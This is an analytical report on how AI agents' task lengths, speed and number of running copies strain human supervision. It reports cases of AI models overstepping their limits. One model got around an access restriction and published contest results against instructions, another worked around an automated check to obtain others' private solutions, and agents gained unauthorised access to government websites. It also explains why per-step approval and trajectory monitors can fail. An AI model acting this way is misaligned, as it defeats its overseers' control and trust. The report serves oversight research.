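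Anthropic's observational study supports only the narrower claim that most use consists of short jobs and that capability isn't the only thing keeping runs short. It doesn't establish whether people could safely allow much longer runs. METR gives two reasons to doubt that they could. Some work needs a success rate above 98% before it is worth automating, and an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more labour. An experiment would settle the question if it gave the same model the same jobs with more or less permission, assigned at random, and counted the damage as well as the successes.

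### Longer requests, with people still stepping in

People are asking AI systems to do longer jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code. A small OpenAI model read a sample of requests and estimated how long an experienced person would need for each without AI. The table shows the share of active individual users who made at least one request above each estimated length.

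| Estimated human time | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Over 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

The share of users with at least one long request rises when people make more requests of any kind. If users were all alike and only the number of requests had changed, that number would have had to grow 2.8-fold to explain the one-hour row and about 14-fold to explain the eight-hour row. No single increase can explain both rows, so the mix of requests probably did shift toward longer jobs.

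The length of those jobs is less certain. The sample was 0.1% of individual users, drawn from those who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Johnston and colleagues checked the estimates against 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. That is a decent result for contest problems, but such problems are self-contained and a poor guide to whether the model can recognise a full day of office work. OpenAI itself describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact" in its summary.

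Johnston and colleagues also measured running time. On 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours, and employees at the 99th percentile recently had about 71 hours of agent work in a day. The 71 hours is a total across agents working in parallel, so it could come from three agents running around the clock or many more running for part of the day.

People still often intervene when agents work on long tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI published results on tasks that its own researchers had given to agents. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were estimated to take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI takes this to mean that agents still need significant steering, though some of those tasks might have succeeded without the intervention.

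The need for steering seems to be shrinking fast. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention in October, up from 13% in March. Success varied by task, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the software that serves models to users. Some work that looked complete contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct, so fewer interventions during a run may just mean more work for people afterwards.

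### Why approving each step stops working

Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic counts these pauses as a kind of oversight. This oversight depends on the model being inclined to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that was often not inclined to do so. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. During limited, monitored internal use, it did things that none of the existing pre-release tests had caught, and OpenAI paused access.

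The model's persistence was one cause. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier in their environment, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it worked on a public contest in training small language models. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit publicly. It spent about an hour getting past a restriction on outside access and then published its results. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it.

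Persistence defeats approval by simple arithmetic. If each attempt at a blocked goal has a small chance $q$ of slipping through, whether because the barrier has a gap or because a reviewer makes a mistake, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If the chance $q$ that an attempt gets past a safeguard is 1%, at least one of a hundred independent attempts will succeed 63% of the time. An agent that learns from each refusal should do better, so a safeguard that looks 99% reliable in a short test may be nearly useless against a run lasting days.

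Another cause was forgetting, as OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and technical work, explains that a long-running agent has to carry its progress and outstanding obligations beyond a single window. A constraint given in the first hour can get lost in the process. Approving each step offers little protection, because the reviewer sees an ordinary-looking command in the ninth hour and would have to remember, without a reminder, that someone ruled it out in the first. Any check that exists only as an instruction to the model can be lost in the same way.

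The hardest failure to catch is a series of acceptable steps that leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. In OpenAI's example, a model that was supposed to solve a problem found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and tried to obtain those instead. When an automatic check blocked it, the model pursued the same goal through steps the check did not recognise. Someone approving actions one at a time would have checked whether each was allowed, but needed to consider what the actions would achieve together.

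The model's comments to the user and its written reasoning both explained that it was trying to get around the check. This is encouraging, because anyone who read the whole record would have understood what was happening. But we can't infer from this example how well reading the record would work with a model that hid its purpose.

An agent's scope can widen without it ever being refused access. In *When AI agents slip the leash*, an article in The Indian Express, Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, says that an agent may gradually gain access to more tools and systems without anyone reconsidering whether its original task still justifies them. "Nothing dramatic happens in any single moment," he says. If an agent is refused access and then tries another route, he would treat that as an alarm in itself.

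### Monitoring the whole trajectory

OpenAI made four changes before it restored access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done during a session. It also added a monitor, an automated system that reviews the agent's whole sequence of steps, or trajectory, instead of judging each action separately. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether it continues.

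Leaving that decision to the user is a weak point, because the user wants the job finished and may get into the habit of dismissing alarms if most of them are false. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no false-alarm rate. Arora's warning also applies: "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." If nobody has written down what an agent may do, a monitor that reads every step still has to guess which steps were not allowed.

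To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

This evidence is weak. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what proportion the safeguards caught. It had also built the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the replay can't show how they would handle a new kind. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model doesn't necessarily repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, because of randomness and because the environment could only be imperfectly reconstructed. When nothing goes wrong in a replay, the safeguards may therefore not be the reason. OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself, and one of them is debatable. In that case the model issued a command that would have shut down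 every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no harm only because the command timed out before running.

OpenAI later expanded the system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes simple detectors that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other models that review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents that can read the full transcript. Alerts now go to human responders, so the system relies less on the user. When OpenAI ran the system on recorded activity from July's breach of the AI company Hugging Face, it raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had broken in. Using a recording avoids the problem that a model may behave differently when rerun, but the test covers only one incident, which the developer chose after the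 fact.

An incident in September is better evidence because it happened live. Business Today reports that a model in training reached the open internet, that the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Catching one breach doesn't show how many others went unnoticed. Since 23 September, OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. The Indian Express reports that the company is searching vast quantities of data to find out how far this went, reportedly at more than $500,000 a day. Some of the agents' runs may predate the new monitors, but the search suggests that OpenAI did not catch all of them as they happened.

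## How fast AI systems work, and what speed does to supervision

In the September incident, a person at OpenAI started reviewing the alert up to 18 minutes after a model reached the open internet. Whether that is quick depends on what a model can do in that time. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 94 tokens a second in early November 2026, according to independent measurements on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. At that rate it could write about 76,000 words in 18 minutes, the length of a novel.

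### Speed, throughput, delay and finishing time

The 94 tokens a second is an operating speed, meaning how fast one running copy produces output. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* measures it from when the first piece of output arrives, so the figure excludes any wait before that.

Throughput is the total output per unit of time from all the copies of a system running on given hardware. Artificial Analysis measures it by sending a system several requests at once and adding up the tokens it generates. A data centre can have very high throughput even when each user receives text slowly. Operating speed limits how quickly a single agent can cause problems, while throughput limits how much output there is to supervise.

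A model can take much longer to start its answer than to write it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's highest-scoring model on the leaderboard, takes about 8 seconds to start at medium effort and 348 seconds at maximum effort, with the same weights. Most of the difference is probably reasoning that the user doesn't see. If Astra reasons as fast as it writes, at 67 tokens a second, then at maximum effort it produces about 23,000 tokens before a 500-token answer, and someone who reads only the answer reads about 2% of the output.

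These delays are less reliable than the speeds. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*, a page on the same model at the same setting, gives 208 seconds to the first token of the answer. For models that display their reasoning, the leaderboard measures the delay only to the first token of the reasoning, so their delays look short. Delay also grows with the amount of text a model has to take into account. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* reports that, with reasoning switched off, each extra stretch of text added more delay than the last for two GPT-5.6 models and a nearly constant amount for two Claude models. An agent may therefore take longer to start each step late in a long run than at the beginning.

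The time to finish a task includes all of this and the waiting as well. If step $i$ has a delay $d_i$, produces $n_i$ tokens at speed $s$, and then waits $w_i$ for a tool, an experiment or a person, the total is

$$T = \sum_i \left(d_i + \frac{n_i}{s} + w_i\right).$$

Two models with the same $s$ can take very different amounts of time to finish a task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score on its main set of tests, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. Both write around 70 tokens a second, so the writing alone takes about 7 minutes for Astra and 19 for Fable. For this reason, *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, recommends that testers control for output length when they compare finishing times.

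### What "human speed" means

Steinhardt measured the speed of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, as of early April 2023, by asking them to count upward from one. He cut each answer off at a set length between 100 and 1,900 tokens, recorded the time, and fitted a straight line to time against length. The slope gives the time per token, excluding the fixed delay. GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute and GPT-3.5 wrote 1,641.

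He took human thought to run at 380 words a minute, a published estimate equal to about 500 tokens a minute. By this measure, GPT-4 ran at human speed and GPT-3.5 about three times as fast. He forecast that systems in 2030 would run at five times human speed, with a middle range of 0.5 to 20 times. He chose five because he expected little practical benefit from going faster.

The human speed in this comparison is uncertain because it depends on how thoughts are counted in words. The figure of 380 words a minute counts the clipped fragments in which people seem to think. According to the research Steinhardt used, the same thoughts expanded into full sentences come to roughly 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second, and by that measure Opus 5.5 is no faster than its user. A phrase like "ten times human speed" can therefore be off by a factor of eleven because of the human estimate alone.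 Reading speed, at about 300 words a minute, is much less ambiguous and more useful to a supervisor.

### Speeds in 2026

At their ordinary settings, the leading models now write roughly eight to eleven times as fast as Steinhardt's figure for human thought. They passed his median forecast more than three years early but are still within his range.

Much faster models exist, but most are weaker. The two fastest on the leaderboard, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5, have no score on the company's index of general ability. The fastest model with a score, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, writes 428 tokens a second and scores 14 on the index, while Opus 5.5 scores 59.

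Special hardware has begun to change this. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on chips from Cerebras (Edwards, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, 2026). In August it began offering a much stronger general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras chips. OpenAI claims this model writes up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). The claim is for a limited preview, and the leaderboard has no independent measurement to compare it with.

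Forecasters had expected such speeds somewhat later. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about very rapid AI progress, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company would run superintelligent AI systems at 50 times human thinking speed, which it equated with 500 words a second. Its table gives 430 tokens a second for the last quarter of 2027. This is 52 times Steinhardt's human rate but only about 320 words a second, so the two figures don't quite agree. If OpenAI's claim is accurate, Ultrafast is already faster than both, though its abilities are far below those the scenario assumes.

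| Model or service | Tokens per second | Multiple of 500 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5, April 2023 | 27 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 67 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 94 | 11 |
| *AI 2027* forecast for late 2027 | 430 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast (OpenAI's figure) | Up to 750 | 90 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 | 141 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 190 |

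The first two rows aren't strictly comparable with the measured 2026 speeds. Many services now use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them together. This makes predictable text faster to generate, which is why Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* calls for a variety of prompts. Counting is very predictable, so Steinhardt's test would probably overstate the usual speed of a service that uses this technique.

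Speed also depends on who runs the model. The developers of vLLM, a free program for serving models, have an interest in showing that it is fast. They report that one provider using it delivered the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 at 230 tokens a second, more than four times the speed most providers reach.

### Buying speed with throughput

To write a token, the chips that run a model have to read its weights from memory. One read can serve many requests at once, so processing requests in large batches uses the hardware efficiently. But the chips must also read each request's own stored context, so every request in a large batch waits longer for its next token. An operator who wants speed uses smaller batches and spreads the model over more chips, so that each chip has less to read.

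Under Steinhardt's rule, a model can run $k^2$ times as fast if its total throughput falls by a factor of $k$. Hardware that runs $k^3$ copies at normal speed can instead run one copy $k^2$ times as fast, which reduces total output from $k^3$ to $k^2$ times that of a single normal-speed copy.

With $k = 5$, 125 copies become one copy running 25 times as fast, and the hardware's total output falls to a fifth. If the original copies ran at 5 times human speed, the fast copy runs at 125 times human speed. It would get through eight hours of human thinking in just under four minutes.

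Dean estimates a steeper trade-off between speed and throughput than Steinhardt does. He calculated that a company with 1,000 chips of a type he expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option is 30 times faster per copy, but its total throughput is almost 15 times lower. Under Steinhardt's rule, the same speedup would reduce throughput only 5.5-fold.

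Prices in 2026 give a rough outside check on Steinhardt's rule, which implies that the 2.5-fold speed-up of Anthropic's Fast Mode should reduce throughput by a factor of about 1.6. The programmer Simon Willison lists prices at which Fast Mode costs six times as much per token as the standard service for long inputs. The price includes whatever profit margin customers will accept, so it doesn't refute the rule, but it gives no evidence that the loss of throughput is as small as the rule implies. Steinhardt himself had noticed that newer chips tended to leave less room for the technique.

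By Dean's figures, a Cerebras chip reads its memory about 5,800 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, but holds half as much data and costs at least 50 times more. Such chips are good for running a few copies of a model very fast, but poor value for storing the contexts of many users.

Paying more can be enough to make a model run ten or more times faster. A company that has tested its supervision arrangements only at 54 tokens a second, roughly the standard speed implied by OpenAI's claim, therefore does not know whether they work at 750.

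### The reader falls behind

A person who reads 300 words a minute gets through about 400 tokens a minute. If an agent writes $s$ tokens a second for an hour, the time needed to read the result is

$$\frac{3600\,s \times 0.75}{300 \times 60} = 0.15\,s \ \text{hours}.$$

A person would need 15 hours to read what a model writes in one hour at 100 tokens a second. At the measured speeds, an hour of output would take 14 hours to read for Opus 5.5 and 10 for Astra. For GPT-4 in April 2023 it would have taken an hour and a quarter, so a diligent reader could nearly keep up even if the model never paused. An hour of output from Ultrafast at its top speed would take 112 hours to read, or nearly three working weeks.

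Agents spend part of each hour waiting for their tools, and an agent that waits half the time produces half as much text to read. Some of that text is routine, and a reviewer can skim it. But a reading speed of 300 words a minute applies to ordinary prose, and checking a program or a proof takes far longer than reading it.

A reviewer who spends one hour on each hour of continuous output from Opus 5.5 can read about 7% of it. If she picks passages at random, she has roughly a 7% chance of finding a short passage that matters. She could do better by choosing where to look, but she would need a way to choose, and the usual candidate is an automated monitor.

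Falling behind is a nuisance when the agent's work can wait for review. It is dangerous when the work takes effect immediately. If a fault does damage at rate $r$, the total before it stops is roughly

$$r \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}}).$$

A faster system can raise $r$, while the three times stay as they are for as long as people are responsible for them.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

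This problem arose in stock markets long before it arose with AI agents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) concerns ordinary software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. The old function had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was full, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. On the morning of 1 August, 212 small customer orders triggered the function,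 which kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many had already gone through.

In about 45 minutes the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

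Knight's staff had time to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that identified the error. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Almost immediately after the market opened, senior staff noticed an unusual position building up in one account, which had a $2 million limit. If the unwanted positions grew evenly and all landed in that account, it passed the limit within the first second. The monitoring tool didn't show the limits or raise alarms automatically, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to fix the problem while the router was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

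The staff failed twice, and speed explains only the second failure. They had an hour and a half before the market opened to look for the problem, and didn't. After it opened they looked immediately, but they couldn't work out what was wrong as fast as the losses grew. The SEC wrote that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

SEC rules require brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that automatically block an order before it leaves if it would exceed a preset limit on credit or capital, or if it looks like a duplicate. Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which pause trading after sharp price moves. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group, but nothing similar for the router or the firm as a whole. When test data left in a live system caused a $7.5 million loss in October 2011, its response was mostly to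 guard against that exact mistake.

With an automatic stop, the loss depends on where someone set the limit and hardly at all on how quickly anyone reacts. People still decide when to restart the system, and they can take their time.

### Where the comparison with trading fails

A trading firm can measure much of its risk in dollars, and a program can check that figure against a limit thousands of times a second. Most things an AI agent might do wrong can't be measured this way. Its spending, emails and file deletions can be capped, and probably should be. But counting actions would not have caught the OpenAI model that posted its contest results publicly, because it made only one submission and the problem was where it sent it.

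Knight's router also could not look for a way around a block. Some agents do, as OpenAI found with its long-running model, so an agent needs an automatic stop that the agent cannot disable or bypass. Stopping can also do harm, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished.

The comparison with Knight overstates the danger of agents in one respect. If a command takes 50 tokens, an agent writing 94 tokens a second can issue at most about two commands a second, and far fewer if it reasons in between. Knight's router made around 1,500 trades a second. The slower pace is only partly reassuring, because a single command can start a program that runs at full machine speed.

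The best-documented agent incident so far, the Hugging Face breach, was also slow by market standards. OpenAI's newer monitoring would have given 30 hours' warning, which is enough time for people to react. Knight's 97 emails are the closer parallel, because an early warning is useful only if someone is responsible for reading it.

### Waiting for the world

The main argument against worrying about speed is that most work involves waiting. Machines take time to run experiments, customers take time to reply, and cells grow at their own pace. Suppose a fraction $f$ of a task's time is the model's own reasoning and writing, and the rest is waiting. Making the model $m$ times as fast then speeds up the whole task by

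$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/m},$$

which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. The results for a 14-fold speed-up like Ultrafast's are modest unless the model's own work takes up nearly all the time:

| Share of time that is the model's own work | Whole task at 14 times the model speed | Limit for an infinitely fast model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times as fast | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2 times |
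| 90% | 6.1 times | 10 times |

Even forecasters who expect very rapid progress accept that the need for experiments will constrain AI systems' research. Steinhardt listed the cost of experiments among the main obstacles to using such systems. Dean expected computing power for experiments to become the bottleneck as AI systems took over research work. He forecast that experiments would grow from 5% of a leading company's computing in 2025 to 35% in late 2027, while running the AI researchers would never take more than 6%.

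OpenAI's own use of Ultrafast suggests the bottleneck is less severe. Its researchers often start experiments in the evening and check the results in the morning, and the company says it now sees this cycle shrinking enough to fit several rounds into a working day. If "several" means three and a night is 12 hours, the cycle becomes four or five times faster, well short of 14 times. The true gain could be smaller, because some of the overnight runs may have finished well before morning.

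The argument holds for laboratory biology and for negotiations with a supplier. It is much weaker for work done entirely on computers, and Steinhardt picked out mathematics and hacking as tasks where a system would have little to wait for. Waiting gives supervisors time to read the agent's record and natural points at which to stop the agent, but it doesn't shorten the record. The 78,000 tokens that Fable used on an average test task would take a person more than three hours to read, whether the model produced them in 19 minutes or over a week.

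Agents sometimes have to wait for their supervisors. If a job takes ten minutes of model time and five minutes of human approval, the approval is a third of the total. If the model becomes 14 times as fast, model time drops to about 43 seconds, and the same five minutes are seven-eighths of the job. Anyone who wants to finish sooner then has little left to cut except the approval. OpenAI says that its engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment when they use Ultrafast during an outage.

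## How many copies can run at once

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Forecasts of how many copies an AI company could run reach into the millions. These figures often count different things, so comparing them requires first defining what counts as one copy.

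### What counts as one copy

A copy is a running process of a model with its own context, meaning the text it is working from. This definition is easy to apply to a single agent doing a single job, but harder in other cases.

Suppose a model is answering a thousand chats at once. The server loads the weights into memory once and uses them to write the next token of many chats in the same pass. Dean would count a thousand copies, because he multiplies the number of loaded models by the number of requests each one handles at a time. We could also count one copy, since there is only one set of weights in memory, but Dean's count suits oversight better because each chat has its own user and instructions and can go wrong when the others don't. An open chat adds to this count only while the model is working on it. If the model works on each chat for six seconds of every minute while the user reads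 or types for the rest, a thousand open chats amount to about a hundred copies running at once.

When an agent starts nine sub-agents, ten copies run at once, or nine if the agent's own process stops while it waits for them. A log that records them as one session undercounts the copies by a factor of nine or ten. If the sub-agents run on a smaller, cheaper model, they are copies of that model, and test results for the main agent's model may not hold for them.

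A long task can also outlast the process that began it. When an agent's context window fills up, the software may start a new process that continues from the first one's notes. Only one of these two copies runs at a time, so a cap on simultaneous copies would not limit how long the work continues. Agent-hours, the number of copies multiplied by the hours each one runs, include that time.

Many forecasts use another unit, the human-equivalent worker, which is the amount one person would produce in a working day on tasks the AI can do. One copy can equal several workers because it writes quickly and can run without stopping. At 100 tokens a second, it produces 8.6 million tokens in 24 hours. That is the output of one person or of 36, depending on how many tokens count as a person's working day.

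### Dividing the cost of training by the cost of running

Training a model takes vastly more computing than using it once, and the company that trained it usually still has the chips afterwards. Steinhardt used this to work out a minimum for the number of copies a company could run. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train (a FLOP is one elementary arithmetic operation on a chip) and needs $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ to produce a token. The computing that went into training it could therefore have produced

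$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{3.5 \times 10^{11}} \approx 9 \times 10^{11} \ \text{tokens}.$$

At 500 tokens a minute, Steinhardt's figure for human thought, this comes to 1.8 billion minutes, or about 3,400 years. The company could run 3,400 copies at human pace for a year, or more copies for a shorter time.

Steinhardt combined two forecasts to estimate that a model in 2030 would be trained with $10^{28}$ FLOP, about 33,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Larger models also take more compute to run. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a finding about how best to use training compute, the optimal model size grows with the square root of training compute, so the ratio of training compute to running compute also grows with the square root, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was roughly four times larger than optimal under this law, so an optimally sized successor would increase that ratio by another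 factor of four. The compute used to train the 2030 model would then be enough to run it for 2.5 million years of work.

Steinhardt then lowered the 180 to about 100, mainly because developers might run short of training text, and arrived at 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. (Multiplying his rounded factors gives 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with the range.) Assuming the training run lasted no more than 1.2 years, he concluded the company could run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed.

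Steinhardt's 1.8 million years are years of thinking around the clock. A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year works less than a quarter of that time, so the 1.8 million years equal 7.9 million ordinary working years.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had estimated that the computing needed to train a human-level model could run 100 million copies of it for a year. He assumed a training budget 100 times as large as Steinhardt's. Under the square-root rule, a budget that large would raise Steinhardt's estimate tenfold, to 18 million, which is still less than a fifth of Karnofsky's.

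The weak point of this method is its assumption about how much compute future models will need to run. Steinhardt's figures imply that his 2030 model would need about 21 trillion FLOP per token. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, needs 100 to 600 billion, which is 35 to 210 times less. If developers keep finding ways to get good results from small models, a method that ties a model's size to its training budget will greatly underestimate how many copies can run at once.

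### Counting the tokens a company produces

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to work out how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI's hardware could supply at the time. It first estimated, in two ways, how many tokens the company produced in a day.

From news reports, Epoch estimated that OpenAI ran its models on computing power equivalent to 480,000 H100s, one of Nvidia's standard AI chips. That is enough for about $10^{25}$ FLOP a day, or between 10 and 100 trillion tokens given the computation GPT-5 needs per token. Epoch also made an estimate from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens. Other companies' software built on the model added perhaps a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two estimates into one with a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

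It then estimated how many tokens make up a person's working day in two ways, which gave very different answers. A person thinking at about 500 tokens a minute gets through 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens are enough for about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task from METR's suite that would take a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same 19 trillion are enough for only 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

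Epoch's combined median estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The token count is more certain than the number of workers, and it can be compared with Steinhardt's forecast. His 1.5 million copies at human speed would write about 1.1 trillion tokens a day. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was already producing about 19 trillion a day, some 17 times as many, five years before the date his forecast was for, though with a much less capable model than he had in mind. If every copy wrote 100 tokens a second, that output would mean an average of about 2.2 million copies running at once.

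### Comparing chips with brains

Other forecasters have divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. Epoch AI applies this method to OpenAI. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, it performs $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ a day, so a company with $10^{25}$ FLOP a day can run about 100,000 copies that each use as much computing power as a brain.

Epoch describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but neither of its figures gives that ratio. Seven million is 70 times 100,000, and the 80 million from the thinking-speed conversion is 800 times 100,000.

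Part of the gap comes from working hours. The brain in this calculation runs all day and night, whereas Epoch's worker stops after eight hours. If both work the same hours, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, and the gap to 7 million shrinks to a factor of 20.

The remaining difference comes from how much computation each token takes. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second while thinking 500 tokens a minute spends about 120 trillion operations on each token, while GPT-5 spends at most 600 billion. Most of what a brain does, such as seeing and keeping a body upright, may have no counterpart in a language model. A token of human thought may also be worth many tokens from a model. Or the $10^{15}$ figure may be wrong, as Epoch acknowledges that it is hard to estimate. Since nobody knows which of these explanations is right, the brain method is the weakest approach for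 a system whose token output can be estimated directly.

### How many copies fit on the chips

For the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean used chip memory to estimate how many copies of a model a leading company would assign to its own research. The chip he expected in 2027 would have 17.8 terabytes of memory. The model's weights would take up 5 terabytes and other uses 1.8, leaving 11 for the copies' contexts. With an average context of 20,000 tokens, each copy would need 25 gigabytes, so 440 copies would fit on a chip.

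A company can run far more copies on short tasks than on long ones, unless it finds a way to compress their contexts. If each agent had to keep 200,000 tokens in its context, as it might on a long job, the memory it needed would grow about tenfold and only 44 copies would fit.

Dean's table goes from 300,000 copies in early 2027 to 600,000 at the end of the year, but his summary gives about 1 million for the same date, and he doesn't explain the difference. At the high speed he expected of each copy, 600,000 copies would write about 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than Epoch's estimate for everything OpenAI produced in 2025.

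| Estimate | For whom | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, training budget | GPT-3 | Years of nonstop thinking | 3,400 |
| Steinhardt, training budget | A model of 2030 | Years of nonstop thinking | 1.8 million (0.4 to 10 million) |
| Karnofsky, training budget | A human-level model | Copies running for a year | 100 million |
| Epoch AI, human thinking speed | OpenAI, 2025 | Workers | 80 million |
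| Epoch AI, tokens per METR task | OpenAI, 2025 | Workers | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain comparison | OpenAI, 2025 | Brains running nonstop | 100,000 |
| Dean, memory and speed | Leading company, late 2027 | Copies used for research | 600,000 |

Much of the spread in the table would remain even if everyone agreed on the hardware. Epoch's two conversions start from the same 19 trillion tokens but give results up to 33 times apart, because the amount of human work GPT-5 does per token varies by task. On the METR tasks, the model used several times as many tokens as a person's thinking would amount to, while Epoch notes that it needs far fewer for translation. A reasonably precise estimate is therefore possible for how many translators a company's chips could replace, but not for how many workers in general.

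Newer chip data would nearly double the median estimate but keep it well within the old interval. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) at the end of 2025. Roughly half of its computing in 2025 went to running models for users. Half of 1.74 million is 870,000, or 1.8 times what Epoch had assumed in October. If nothing else changed, the median would rise from 7 million workers to about 13 million. OpenAI has since committed to spending about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025.

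### How many copies people actually run

OpenAI's staff are among the heaviest users of agents anywhere. By OpenAI's count, those at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day in June 2026. Sixty agent-hours is an average of 2.5 copies running at once over 24 hours, or seven to eight over an eight-hour working day. One person can still keep track of that many jobs, though not of every step in them.

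Anthropic's figure of 30,000 is a different kind of number because it covers a whole platform. It comes from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives it as "over 30,000". The figure excludes agents that Anthropic's customers run and any on Anthropic's less-used internal platforms.

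Even 30,000 agents are few compared with what the hardware could support. If each wrote 100 tokens a second without pausing, together they would produce 0.26 trillion tokens a day, about 1.4% of Epoch's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. The actual total is probably lower, because agents spend time waiting for tools. The estimates of millions of copies therefore describe capacity, most of which is used for other things, including ordinary chats.

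Anthropic's 30,000 agents do not seem to be equivalent to 30,000 extra researchers. Epoch estimated in 2025 that all the leading AI companies together had on the order of 10,000 employees. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes an outside review that found Anthropic was developing its AI only about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a large change for a company of its size, but much less than one might expect from adding three times the whole industry's staff.

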